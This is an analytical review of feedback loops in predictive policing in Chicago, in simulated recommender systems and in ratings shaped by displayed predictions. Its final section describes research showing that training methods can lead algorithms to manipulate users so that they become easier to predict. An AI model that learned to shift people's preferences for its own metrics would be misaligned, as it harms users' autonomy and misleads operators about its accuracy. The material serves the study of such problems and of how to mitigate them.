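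The increase in arrests for shootings was statistically significant, but it is based on nine people from the list and five from the matched comparison group. The rate for listed people is 2.1 percent (nine of 426). The comparison rate is 1.8 percent if the five come from a group of 273, or 1.2 percent if the weights scale the group up to 426. Either way, the unadjusted ratio is below 2, so the factor of 2.88 depends heavily on the regression adjustments. One would expect those adjustments to lower the ratio, because the listed people had higher risk scores to begin with. Saunders and colleagues tested five outcomes related to gun violence, and a standard correction for multiple tests raises the p-value for shooting arrests from about 0.014 to 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

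### Leads for open cases, or unmeasured risk

Saunders and colleagues estimated that almost none of the link between being listed and being arrested for a shooting came from officers having more contact with listed people. In the units of their regression, the path through police contact contributed about 0.01 and the direct path 1.06. Contact cards do show more recorded encounters with listed people, though some of the increase may reflect better record keeping by officers whose commanders had told them to make contact.

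The police department offered another explanation, which Saunders and colleagues consider plausible: after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. This could lead to an arrest without any earlier stop. One commentator, quoted by Fortune (2016), called the result a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list."

If this explanation is right, an arrest partly measures whether someone was on the list. Suppose that out of 1,000 people on the list and 1,000 people off it, 50 in each group shoot someone over the next 18 months. Detectives who check the list first might solve 40 percent of the shootings by listed people and 20 percent of the others. Police would then arrest 20 people on the list and 10 off it. Even if every arrest were of the right person, the people on the list would seem twice as dangerous as the rest.

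This differs from the way patrols distort records of drug crime. Police hear about most shootings whether or not they have a list, so the list mainly affects whose name they attach to the crime. A test on records from before March 2013 could not have revealed the effect, because detectives had no list to consult.

Police leaders treated such arrests as evidence that the list worked. After a violent Memorial Day weekend in 2016, Superintendent Eddie Johnson said that 80 percent of the people shot and all of the identified offenders were on it, and concluded that "we are looking at the right people" (FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago's top cop addresses Memorial Day violence, summer crime*). The figure for victims is better evidence than the figure for offenders, because if officers search a list for suspects, the offenders they identify will tend to be on it. The model may also have scored nearly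 everyone with a recent arrest by then, in which case being on the list meant little.

The alternative explanation is that the listed people were more likely to shoot someone, for reasons missing from the data. This is quite possible given how the department compiled the list. If officers knew that someone was feuding with a rival, the operations center could add that person, while the comparison group would contain people with similar records and no feud. The contact analysis cannot separate the two explanations, because both would produce more arrests without more stops.

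Saunders and colleagues support the leads explanation by noting that people who commit shootings are often victims too, yet the listed people were not shot more often. This is weak evidence, because the interval for shooting victims extends to 1.75. The dates of the shootings might have helped, because a list used to solve old cases should lead to arrests for shootings that happened before it existed. But the files gave a date for only five of the nine arrests, and four of those five shootings came after the list. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the program had provoked violence, but could not rule it out.

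Based on the department's account, officers probably used the list to find suspects at least sometimes, but there were too few arrests to tell how much of the difference this caused. Choosing at random whom to list would have removed the problem of unmeasured risk. Comparing victims as well as arrests would have helped show whether listing changed people's behavior or only police work.

### Later versions

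The institute produced six versions of the model, the last under a new name, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. Later versions used arrests more directly. The version behind the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* dataset, which covers August 2012 to July 2016, counted arrests for violent offenses, drugs and unlawful use of weapons. It also used gang affiliation, age at latest arrest, the trend in recent criminal activity, and the number of times a person had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault. The last version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation but kept the other two arrest counts.

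Arrests were also part of the outcome being predicted. The Chicago Police Department described the last version as estimating a person's risk of becoming "a victim or arrestee" in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. One arrest could therefore raise a person's score, and a later arrest in a shooting or homicide could count as confirming it.

Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues avoided this in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022) by training a model on Chicago police records to predict only who would be shot, an outcome that detectives cannot produce by consulting a list. They argue that nobody can check how well predictions of shooting arrests match actual shooting, because the police never identify many of the shooters. Of the 500 people their model ranked highest, almost 17 percent were shot in the following 18 months. The model could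 make predictions only for people with earlier police records, so it made none for 22 percent of Black male victims and at least half of the victims in other groups.

Arrests seem to have had a smaller influence on the scores than critics feared. The New York Times' *Inside the Algorithm That Tries to Predict Gun Violence in Chicago* (2017) estimated the weights from the city's data. Age mattered most, with scores falling by about 40 points per decade, and being the victim of a shooting or assault mattered much more than arrests for weapons or drugs. Because the model used age at latest arrest, a new arrest could lower a score. By the Times' estimate, someone last arrested at 20 and arrested again at 25 would lose about 20 points for age, which might outweigh the points gained for the arrest.

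The Times also found that more than a third of people with the maximum score of 500 were involved in a shooting or murder in 2016. This somewhat overstates how well the model predicted violence, because the scores included data up to July of that year. Someone with a score of 460 who was shot in April would have had a score of about 480 by July. The Times judged the effect to be small.

### The inspector general's review

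The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) called the scores unreliable. Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, whether or not they were convicted, but gunshot victims with no arrests did not. Nearly 400,000 people had scores by July 2018. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they left out more than two years of arrests and injuries.

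The department said the last model played no part in enforcement decisions. But according to the inspector general, a high score could lead to a "custom notification," a visit to warn someone and offer services, and department rules allowed harsher charges if police later arrested that person. District commanders could also use the scores to select people for a program of tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers mentioned scores in arrest reports. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose people for targeted busts.

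Neither the department nor RAND evaluated versions 2 through 5. When RAND published its study of version 1, the department announced it was already using version 5. *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (Hollywood, 2024) reports that the department never worked out how to use the last version either, and that nobody validated it in operation.

The program ended on November 1, 2019, a month after its federal grant expired. The department had no plan to pay for it without the grant, and the institute had not yet handed over the algorithm. The program therefore seems more likely to have ended for lack of money and preparation than because of any finding about feedback.

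### How much of the loop is documented

A full feedback loop would need each of the following links:

| Link | Evidence in Chicago |
|---|---|
| Arrests affect scores | Documented in the models' inputs |
| Listing increases recorded police contact | Supported by the 2013 evaluation, though some of the increase may be extra paperwork |
| Listing increases arrests | Uncertain: more shooting arrests, but no clear increase in arrests overall |
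| The extra arrests raise the same people's later scores | Inferred from the inputs |
| Higher scores bring still more arrests | Inferred from the ways police used the scores |

The loop also had few chances to repeat. Hollywood notes that the first list never changed during the evaluation year, so arrests it caused could not alter it then. Later versions could have been affected by such arrests until August 2016, and so could the last model when the department launched it in January 2019. The evidence from Chicago that a list can affect the arrests used to judge it is stronger than the evidence of runaway feedback in anyone's score.

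The LASER program in Los Angeles had a more direct loop. A speaker at the National Academies workshop explained that police sought out people with high scores, and each "quality police contact" added a point. A score could therefore rise because officers had acted on it, even if they found no crime.

American police now rarely use person-based prediction of this kind, but *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a federal algorithm that flags vehicles for stops based on their routes. The agency keeps operational details secret, and the public does not know whether the results of those stops are fed back into the model.

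## Simulated recommenders retrained on the choices they influenced

Suppose a music site has two songs that its users like equally, and a fifth of visitors play whichever one is at the top of the page. The site puts song A there on 900 of 1,000 visits and song B on the other 100, so A gets 180 plays and B gets 20. Judging by total plays, A seems nine times as popular, just as patrol records made one of two equally safe districts look nine times as dangerous.

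A site that logs every showing can divide plays by showings and get 20 percent for both songs, which is the basic idea behind corrections for exposure. But many recommenders learn only from what users played or bought, so the distortion stays in their data.

Outsiders can rarely watch a commercial platform through many rounds of retraining, so most research on these feedback loops uses simulated users.

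### Fixed tastes and repeated training

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed, so a shift in taste could not explain any increase in the similarity of their choices.

In each round, every user picked one item they had not picked before. Users had a good but imperfect idea of how much they would enjoy each item, and they favored items near the top of the list. The simulation multiplied the expected enjoyment of the item in nth place by n^(−0.8), so a user would choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to enjoy it more than six times as much. The simulation also mixed ten new items into the recommendations each round.

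Chaney and colleagues compared six ways of ordering the list:

- Popularity puts the most-chosen items first and gives everyone the same list.
- Content filtering matches the attributes of items to those a user has chosen before.
- Social filtering favors items that the user's contacts have chosen.
- Matrix factorization infers hidden tastes from the whole table of who chose what.
- Random ordering ignores all data.
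- Ideal ordering uses each user's true enjoyment, which no real system knows.

The simulations used two training schedules, each covering 100 rounds. In the first, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, then the recommenders trained once and ran for the remaining 50. In the second, the recommenders started after 10 rounds and retrained every round after that on all the choices users had made so far.

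Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users' behavior became by pairing each user with the most similar other user, according to the recommender, and calculating the pair's Jaccard index. This is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two users have each chosen 40 items and have 10 in common, the index is 10/70, or 0.14. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices anyway, so the team compared each pair's index with the same pair's index under ideal recommendations.

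After a single training, similarity rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level under all four realistic algorithms and kept rising, without a corresponding gain in enjoyment. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from the published description, ran it 400 times, and got broadly the same results, including much stronger homogenization under repeated training.

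But the two schedules differ in more than retraining. A system that trained once could recommend only items from the first 50 rounds, and since nobody chose an item twice, users used up the best of them. That alone could have made their later choices more varied. The system also learned from 50 rounds of choices that no algorithm had influenced, compared with 10 for the system that retrained.

The evidence that homogenization harms users is weaker. Users whose enjoyment fell furthest below the ideal tended to make choices most like those of their nearest neighbor. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that some users were pushed into worse choices. But poor predictions for a user with unusual tastes will probably both reduce that user's enjoyment and lead to recommendations that suit the majority, so the correlation does not establish that similarity caused the lower enjoyment.

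Similarity between users' choices is also distinct from concentration on popular items. Matrix factorization and content filtering made users' choices about equally similar, but matrix factorization spread them less evenly across the catalog.

### Which users to compare

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, found that one of these results depends on a single line of code. While replicating the study, they at first paired users by their true tastes instead of by the recommender's estimate of them, and matrix factorization and content filtering then homogenized behavior less than the ideal recommender did.

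The reversal makes sense because the two methods pair people differently. When two people have the same tastes, an ideal recommender gives them much the same items, but a real one makes different errors about each person, so their items are less similar. The original method pairs people whom the algorithm treats as alike, so it naturally gives them similar lists. Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable.

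Chaney and colleagues also compared users paired at random, which avoids the problem because neither the algorithm nor the users' tastes determine the pairs. All four realistic algorithms again made users' behavior more alike than ideal recommendations did. Popularity had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. The simulation supports the claim that retrained recommenders make a whole population more alike, but whether they make people with similar tastes too similar depends on how similarity is defined.

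### Testing a new algorithm on old clicks

Developers often compare algorithms by how well each predicts choices in logged data. Chaney and colleagues warn that if an earlier recommender influenced those choices, the comparison favors algorithms that resemble that recommender.

In the two-song example, 180 of the 200 plays in the log are of song A. A new system that ranks A first will match 90 percent of the recorded plays, and one that ranks B first will match 10 percent, even though users would be equally happy with either.

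Chaney and colleagues apply this argument to two public sources of test data. MovieLens, a research website, recommends films by collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in many users' past behavior, so algorithms of that kind will probably do well on its data. Douban, a Chinese service, displays popularity features, which should favor algorithms that take popularity into account. Chaney and colleagues do not measure the size of either advantage. They recommend that platforms record each user's behavior together with the recommender that was running at the time. In a preliminary test, giving the logged choices different weights during retraining raised enjoyment and reduced homogenization.

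### Interests that respond to exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, dropped the assumption of fixed tastes. They simulated one user, whose interest in item a at time t is a number μₜ(a), positive for items the user likes and negative for the rest. At each step the system shows five items, and the user clicks on each with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−μ)). Interest in each item shown then changes:

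μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) + δ(a) if the user clicks,

μₜ₊₁(a) = μₜ(a) − δ(a) if the user does not.

The step size δ(a) is fixed for each item, at a random value between −0.01 and 0.01.

If a user's interest in an item starts at 0.5, the user clicks 62 percent of the time at first. With δ = 0.01, interest then rises by 0.01 × (0.62 − 0.38), or about 0.0024, per showing on average. If interest starts at −0.5, it falls by the same amount. Small initial differences therefore grow. If interest follows its average path, the item that started at 0.5 gets a click 99 percent of the time after about 600 showings. Interest keeps rising after that, but the click rate can hardly change.

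Jiang and colleagues prove when interest in an item drifts without bound, provided the system keeps showing the item forever. Their theorems cover two kinds of drift:

- In weak degeneracy, interest eventually exceeds any limit, though it may come back in between. Apart from a technical continuity condition, this requires only a threshold above which each showing has some chance of raising interest, and below which each has some chance of lowering it.
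- In strong degeneracy, interest goes to plus or minus infinity and does not return. This also requires that no single step exceed a fixed size. The average step must be upward by at least some fixed amount when interest is high enough, and downward by at least that amount when it is low enough.

The paper states that every item in the simulation meets the conditions for strong degeneracy, but only items with a positive δ do. When δ is negative, a click reduces interest, as when someone tires of a song. High interest then brings many clicks, which lower it, and low interest brings few, which lets it recover. Interest in about half of the simulated items should therefore hover around zero. In the paper's simpler linear model, μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, interest likewise grows exponentially if k is positive but settles at −b/k if k is between −2 and 0. Lasting drift occurs only if exposure reinforces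 interest, which the paper assumes rather than measures.

When exposure reinforces interest, the choice of recommender affects how fast interests drift. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders on a catalog of 100 items. Interests drifted fastest under a system that knew each item's δ and showed the five items with the highest values. Drift was next fastest under an "oracle" that knew the user's exact interests and showed the five strongest. The oracle would have scored perfectly on a test of predictive accuracy. Two learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), produced slower drift because they sometimes tried items they knew little about. Drift was slowest under random selection, but it still occurred because each item appeared 5 percent of the time. Under the other four systems, the items shown soon narrowed to about five.

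Jiang and colleagues tested random exploration by adding noise to the oracle's scores. A little noise sped up the drift, but more noise slowed it. Without noise, the oracle kept showing whatever the user had liked at the start, whereas a little noise led it to show items that reinforced interest faster.

Adding new items can stop the drift altogether. With a fixed catalog, the system must keep showing at least one item repeatedly, but with a growing one it can limit how often it shows each item. Over 10,000 steps, the catalog grew from 100 items to 600 in one run and to about 50,000 in another. The faster run added five items per step, the same number the user saw. Even with slow growth, random selection stopped the drift, and UCB, which always tries unseen items first, very nearly did. Thompson sampling stopped it only with the faster growth. The two systems with perfect knowledge drifted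 in both runs, because new items have no effect unless the system shows them.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

More recent simulations start from real purchases and song plays. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. Their follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), used data from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. The items are product categories on Amazon, such as coffee or vitamins, and artists on Last.fm.

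Both papers fit each recommender to six months of real data and then simulate 24 months. Each day, a simulated customer buys as many items as the real one did. For each purchase, the customer picks from the recommender's list of 20 items with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer picks from a separate set made up of 40 percent generally popular items, 40 percent items the customer has often bought before, and 20 percent items new to the customer.

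The recommender retrains at the end of every month. The 2025 simulation trained it on the latest four months of data. The 2026 version used the full record during the first year, and then the latest 12 months plus the original data.

The papers measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a few. They calculate it for each user's purchases and for everyone's combined. At the end of the 24 months, moving from no adoption to full adoption had these effects:

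| Measure | Amazon, 2025 paper | Amazon, 2026 paper | Last.fm, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of each user's choices | Down 11 to 35 percent | Small changes, mostly down | Down sharply under every system |
| Unevenness of total demand | Up for most systems, by as much as 28 percent | Generally up, from 0.71 to 0.95 in one case | Small changes |
| Similarity between users | From down 33 percent to up 110 percent | More than doubled under three systems | Up 15 percent at most |

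In one Amazon simulation, raising the adoption rate from 20 to 80 percent increased coffee purchases by 36 percent and cut purchases of electrical outlets by 86 percent. Last.fm showed much less concentration, probably because its listeners had over 9,000 artists to choose from and their histories overlapped little. The effects on Amazon also depended on the algorithm. The neural recommender NeuMF left total demand about as diverse as before and made users less alike, while LightGCN, which analyzes the network of users and items, produced the 110 percent increase in similarity.

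### How individual choice can widen while demand narrows

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which four users each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but nobody consumes C or D.

LightGCN had a similar effect when customers always followed its recommendations. It recommended only the 20 most popular categories, so customers who had mostly bought a few favorites spread their purchases more evenly over those 20. Because every customer was buying from the same 20, total demand became more concentrated.

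The individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly a user's choices are spread across the items they have chosen at least once, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a wider range of items. Someone who buys nothing but coffee scores 0, the same as someone who buys 50 things equally often. Someone who buys coffee nine times and tea once scores 0.4. Under one system on Last.fm, listeners only divided their attention more evenly among artists they already knew, and Barlacchi and colleagues warn against calling this exploration.

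The 2026 paper also revises the 2025 paper's conclusion that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. The 2025 paper based that conclusion on a comparison of different adoption rates at the end of the simulation. When the adoption rate stayed fixed, each user's choices became less even over the two years, under every system and on both datasets. In an invented example where a higher score means less even choices, the average score might rise from 0.50 to 0.60 among people who ignore recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 among people who follow them. The followers' choices end up more even than the other group's, but less even than they were at the start.

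Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but it occurred at every adoption rate they tested, including zero. At that rate nobody follows the recommender, so it cannot narrow people's choices. The simulated customers' habits could be responsible, because 40 percent of the items they consider on their own come from their past purchases.

The measure may also rise simply because the record gets longer. Suppose a customer buys coffee half the time and divides the rest of their purchases equally among ten other items. After four purchases, the record might contain two coffees and one each of two other items, for a Gini coefficient of 0.17. After 400, it would contain about 200 coffees and 20 of each other item, for a coefficient of 0.41, although the customer's tastes haven't changed. This would affect the results if the simulation counts each user's whole history,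 as the paper's definition suggests.

The evidence that recommenders concentrate total demand is better, at least for Amazon, because concentration on Amazon at first rose faster when more people followed the recommendations. The rise then slowed, and concentration appeared to be leveling off. In the urn model with unequal crime rates, by contrast, every patrol ends up in one district.

Neither paper includes a recommender that stops retraining, so the results do not separate the feedback loop from the immediate effect of choosing from a short list. The distinction matters for testing before deployment because an operator can inspect the list at launch. In the 2026 paper's initial test on Amazon data, three of the eight systems (SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR) recommended only 2 to 7 percent of the catalog, while the others recommended at least 39 percent. Those three later concentrated demand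 most sharply as adoption rose. Predictive accuracy did not indicate which systems would do this, since BPR ranked third of the eight. The pattern comes from eight systems on one dataset, but an operator can easily check how much of the catalog a system recommends.

*Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) recommends using simulation to catch problems that would otherwise appear only after deployment, but cautions that success in a simulation does not guarantee success on a real platform.

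### Different users, different results

The simulated Amazon customers have no price sensitivity, brand loyalty or desire for novelty, as Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge. They also have hardly any personal tastes. When a customer chooses without the recommender, the formula scores each item by its overall popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise. It also includes the customer's average activity, but this is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. Personal taste therefore affects the choice only through the candidates taken from past purchases. This probably exaggerates how readily people converge on popular items.

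The effect on individuals can reverse under a different model of how people choose. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019), users who are unsure what they will like infer it from similar items they have tried, so their choices narrow over time even without a recommender. Recommendations reduce this narrowing but make users' choices more alike.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used a language model instead of a formula to simulate about 4,900 buyers of office products and 19,400 buyers of toys. Each simulated buyer had a profile based on a real purchase history and chose one of five recommended items in each of 15 cycles. The recommenders were retrained after every cycle. The range of categories shown to each user narrowed in most cases, but generally less under generative recommenders, which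 build an item's code piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

The results for similarity between users were less consistent. For office products, the average overlap between two users' lists ended at 0.064 under OneRec, a generative system, and at 0.223 under SASRec, a traditional one. For toys, OneRec ended slightly higher, at 0.057 compared with SASRec's 0.050. The simulated buyers had to choose something from the list every time, so the simulation leaves out the searching and browsing that might offset the loop on a real site.

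Studies of real users have found both patterns. Holtz and colleagues analyzed a two-week experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. Some saw podcasts chosen to match their music listening, and others saw the ten most popular among people of their age group, gender and country. Personalized recommendations increased podcast streams by 29 percent. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, individual diversity across categories was about 12 percent lower with personalized recommendations, while diversity across users was 6 percent higher. The Amazon simulations found the opposite. Holtz and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar that agrees with the simulations, in which recommendations left individual diversity unchanged or higher and reduced total diversity. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes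 a simulation by Fleder and Hosanagar in which recommendations concentrated choices on a few items. A later study with the same simulation settings found that recommendations can make each person's purchases more diverse and total sales less diverse.

Different comparison groups may explain part of the conflict. The Spotify experiment compared personalized recommendations with a list of popular podcasts, which pushes people toward the same items, so personalization spread listeners out. The Amazon simulations compared recommendations with no recommendations. The Spotify experiment also did not test a feedback loop, because neither group's recommendations changed in response to what people streamed.

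## Ratings that move toward the displayed prediction

Many services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item and later ask them to rate it. The operator then uses the ratings to check its predictions and retrain the model. If the displayed prediction influences the rating, this creates a feedback loop, even when every user sees the same items. For example, two people can rate the same episode differently because they saw different predictions.

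### Experiments with falsified predictions

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate films they had already rated. Without a displayed prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the displayed "prediction" was one point above or below a person's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. However, users could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

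Those users had already seen the films, so they may have relied on the displayed number when they didn't remember a film well. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ruled out that explanation in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, by collecting ratings immediately after people watched or read something new.

In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, some before the episode and some after it. Those who saw the high prediction beforehand rated the episode 3.48 on average, and those who saw the low one beforehand rated it 2.78. A control group that saw no prediction gave it an average of 3.22.

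The other two experiments used a working recommender. In one, 197 people each watched a show they had not seen. The researchers displayed the system's real prediction, the prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or nothing. In the other, 61 people rated 50 jokes and then saw predictions for 40 more. The researchers had shifted 30 of those predictions up or down by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. On average, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars for every star the prediction was shifted, and the relationship was roughly linear.

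Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues studied joke ratings again in *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (2019). They raised or lowered real predictions by one star and tested seven ways of displaying them, including numbers, stars, graphical bars and a binary display. Ratings moved toward the false prediction with all seven displays.

| Experiment | Gap between high and low predictions | Resulting gap in ratings | Shift per star (author's calculation) |
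|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before viewing | 3 stars | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, prediction shown after viewing | 3 stars | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, system described as still in development | 3 stars | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various TV shows, altered real predictions | 3 stars | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered real predictions | 3 stars | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Jokes, seven displays (2019) | 2 stars | 0.45 to 0.80 | 0.22 to 0.40 |

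Adomavicius and colleagues concluded in 2013 that the effect depends on how reliable people believe the system to be, because the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer significant when they told participants the system was still in development. But that difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, calculated from the published figures, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that displayed predictions move ratings is much stronger than the evidence about what weakens the effect.

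Comparing average ratings would not have revealed the influence of the real predictions. In the experiment with various TV shows, people who saw an unaltered prediction rated the show an average of 0.13 stars above it, and people who were not shown the prediction rated the show 0.14 stars above it. If a system's predictions are too high as often as they are too low, they raise some ratings and lower others, and these effects cancel out in the average. An operator that checked only whether the display changed average ratings could therefore conclude that the display was harmless.

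*Songs of a Future Past* (Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli, 2020) found no such influence on purchases. Participants explored songs at leisure and then bought some with real money, and star ratings, download counts and recommendations did not affect what they bought. Choosing a purchase after careful listening is a different task from rating a joke, and the result is a reason not to apply a shift of 0.35 stars to every decision a recommender might influence.

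### The effect on measured accuracy

Suppose, as an illustration, that a viewer's own opinion of a film is 3 stars, the system predicts 4.5, and ratings move a third of the way toward the displayed prediction. The viewer gives 3.5 stars. The prediction was wrong by 1.5 stars, but the operator measures an error of only 1. In general, if t is the viewer's own opinion, p the prediction and w the fraction of the distance that the rating moves, then

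stated rating = t + w(p − t),

measured error = (1 − w) × |p − t|.

If ratings move a third of the way toward the displayed prediction (w = 1/3), every error shrinks by a third even though the model has not improved. Many operators square the errors before averaging them, and that average falls by five ninths.

The display can also make the less accurate of two models appear more accurate. Suppose the viewer's opinion is again 3 stars. Model A predicts 4.2, and the viewer sees that number and gives 3.4, so A's measured error is 0.8. Model B, which the operator is considering as a replacement, would have predicted 2.4, for a measured error of 1.0. B therefore appears less accurate, although its true error of 0.6 is half of A's 1.2. This reversal happens only when one model's prediction is too high and the other's is too low, but the display always pulls ratings toward the predictions of the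 model already in use.

Retraining on distorted ratings carries the distortion into later predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that distorted ratings contaminate users' later inputs to the system and make manipulation possible. In this simple version, though, the loop does not run away. If the operator retrains only on the latest ratings, the next prediction is 3.5, the next group of viewers gives ratings of about 3.2, and the predictions approach the true value of 3. They approach it more slowly if the operator also keeps the older ratings.

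An operator can measure the effect before launch with an experiment similar to those above, since the shift appears within a single session. After launch, it can hide the prediction from a random selection of users and score the model only on their ratings. It could not detect the effect from a log like the one Xie and colleagues propose, because any reasonably good model predicts high ratings for items that users rate highly.

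### Did tastes change, or only the ratings?

A person who gives a film 3.5 stars after seeing a high prediction may have enjoyed it more because of the prediction, in which case the rating accurately records a changed opinion. Or the prediction may have changed their rating without changing how much they enjoyed the film, which makes the rating an error.

The timing of the prediction in the sitcom experiment favors the second explanation. A prediction shown after the episode cannot change how funny the episode seemed while it was playing, yet the effect was not significantly smaller than when the prediction came first. The prediction therefore seems to influence people largely as they form an answer, though seeing it afterward might still change how they remember the episode.

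In the 2019 paper's second experiment, people saw predictions as either numbers or graphical bars, then gave ratings in either the same format or the other one. If they were just repeating a number they had seen, the effect should have nearly disappeared when they had to answer on a bar. Ratings after high and low predictions differed by 0.70 to 0.79 stars when the formats matched and by 0.49 to 0.55 when they did not. Matching formats seem to account for part of the effect, but most of it remained when the formats differed. This does not prove that people's tastes changed, because a person can copy the approximate position of a number onto a bar.

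*Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk abstract from the Erasmus Research Institute of Management, reports that displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. This suggests that the effect extends beyond ratings. But like a rating, the amount is a number people have to come up with on the spot, and a high displayed rating could influence it without making the item more enjoyable.

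More informative tests would look at behavior after the prediction is removed. Researchers could ask the same people to rate the episode again a month later, without showing them a number. If the prediction had changed only the ratings people gave, the two groups' ratings should converge, but if it had changed their opinions, at least some of the gap should remain. Researchers could also offer everyone a second episode and count how many in each group finish it. Neither measure is perfect, since people may remember their earlier rating, but a difference on either would be harder to attribute to how people use a five-star scale.

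### How training can favor changing the user

In these experiments, researchers chose the false predictions, but a learning algorithm could arrive at influential outputs without anyone choosing them. It can predict a user's clicks more accurately either by modeling the user better or by making the user more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examine when training leads an algorithm to make users more predictable. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes.

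An algorithm trained only on its immediate error usually cannot learn to change users, because doing so reduces its error only later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users hidden, because the change would improve performance but training does not reward it. They built two very small test environments to find out which training methods reveal this incentive.

In the prediction test, the algorithm repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if the algorithm guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. The algorithm fails the test if it learns to make this worse guess to reduce its later error.

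The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an algorithm plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point now and costs a full point on the next step:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

The researchers set the algorithm to maximize only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it shows that training has favored actions that improve the algorithm's future conditions.

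Ordinary training methods almost always passed both tests. The results changed when the researchers added population-based training, a common way to tune settings such as the learning rate. This method trains many copies of an algorithm in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the settings. A copy that happens to have improved its own conditions scores well at the end of an interval, so the method copies it. Failures became more common with larger populations and shorter intervals, although the measure of performance stayed the same.

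Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without a population of copies, and for a reason other than looking further ahead. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. An algorithm that cooperates has usually cooperated on the previous step too, in which case it receives 0, while one that keeps defecting usually receives −0.5. The estimated values of cooperation and defection can therefore be about equal, even though defecting yields half a point more after either previous move.

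Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing one type of user an article at the top of the page always increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of user types also changed faster, and typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

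A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it makes better choices. To allow for this, the researchers compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, population-based training was associated with more change in users, but below that level it was associated with less. The simulation shows that a method for tuning a model can increase the change, but not how often real sites have this problem, because it made users change by design.

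The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the copies through separate environments, so a copy that makes its users easier to predict then moves on and another copy gets the benefit. Context swapping reduced failures in both small tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with ten copies and the shortest interval, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

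The finding probably matters beyond population-based training. Suppose a platform runs several versions of its recommender for a month, each with its own users, and keeps the version with the most engagement. Even if each version learned only from immediate clicks, the platform could end up keeping one that made its users easier to please or drove away those who were hard to predict.

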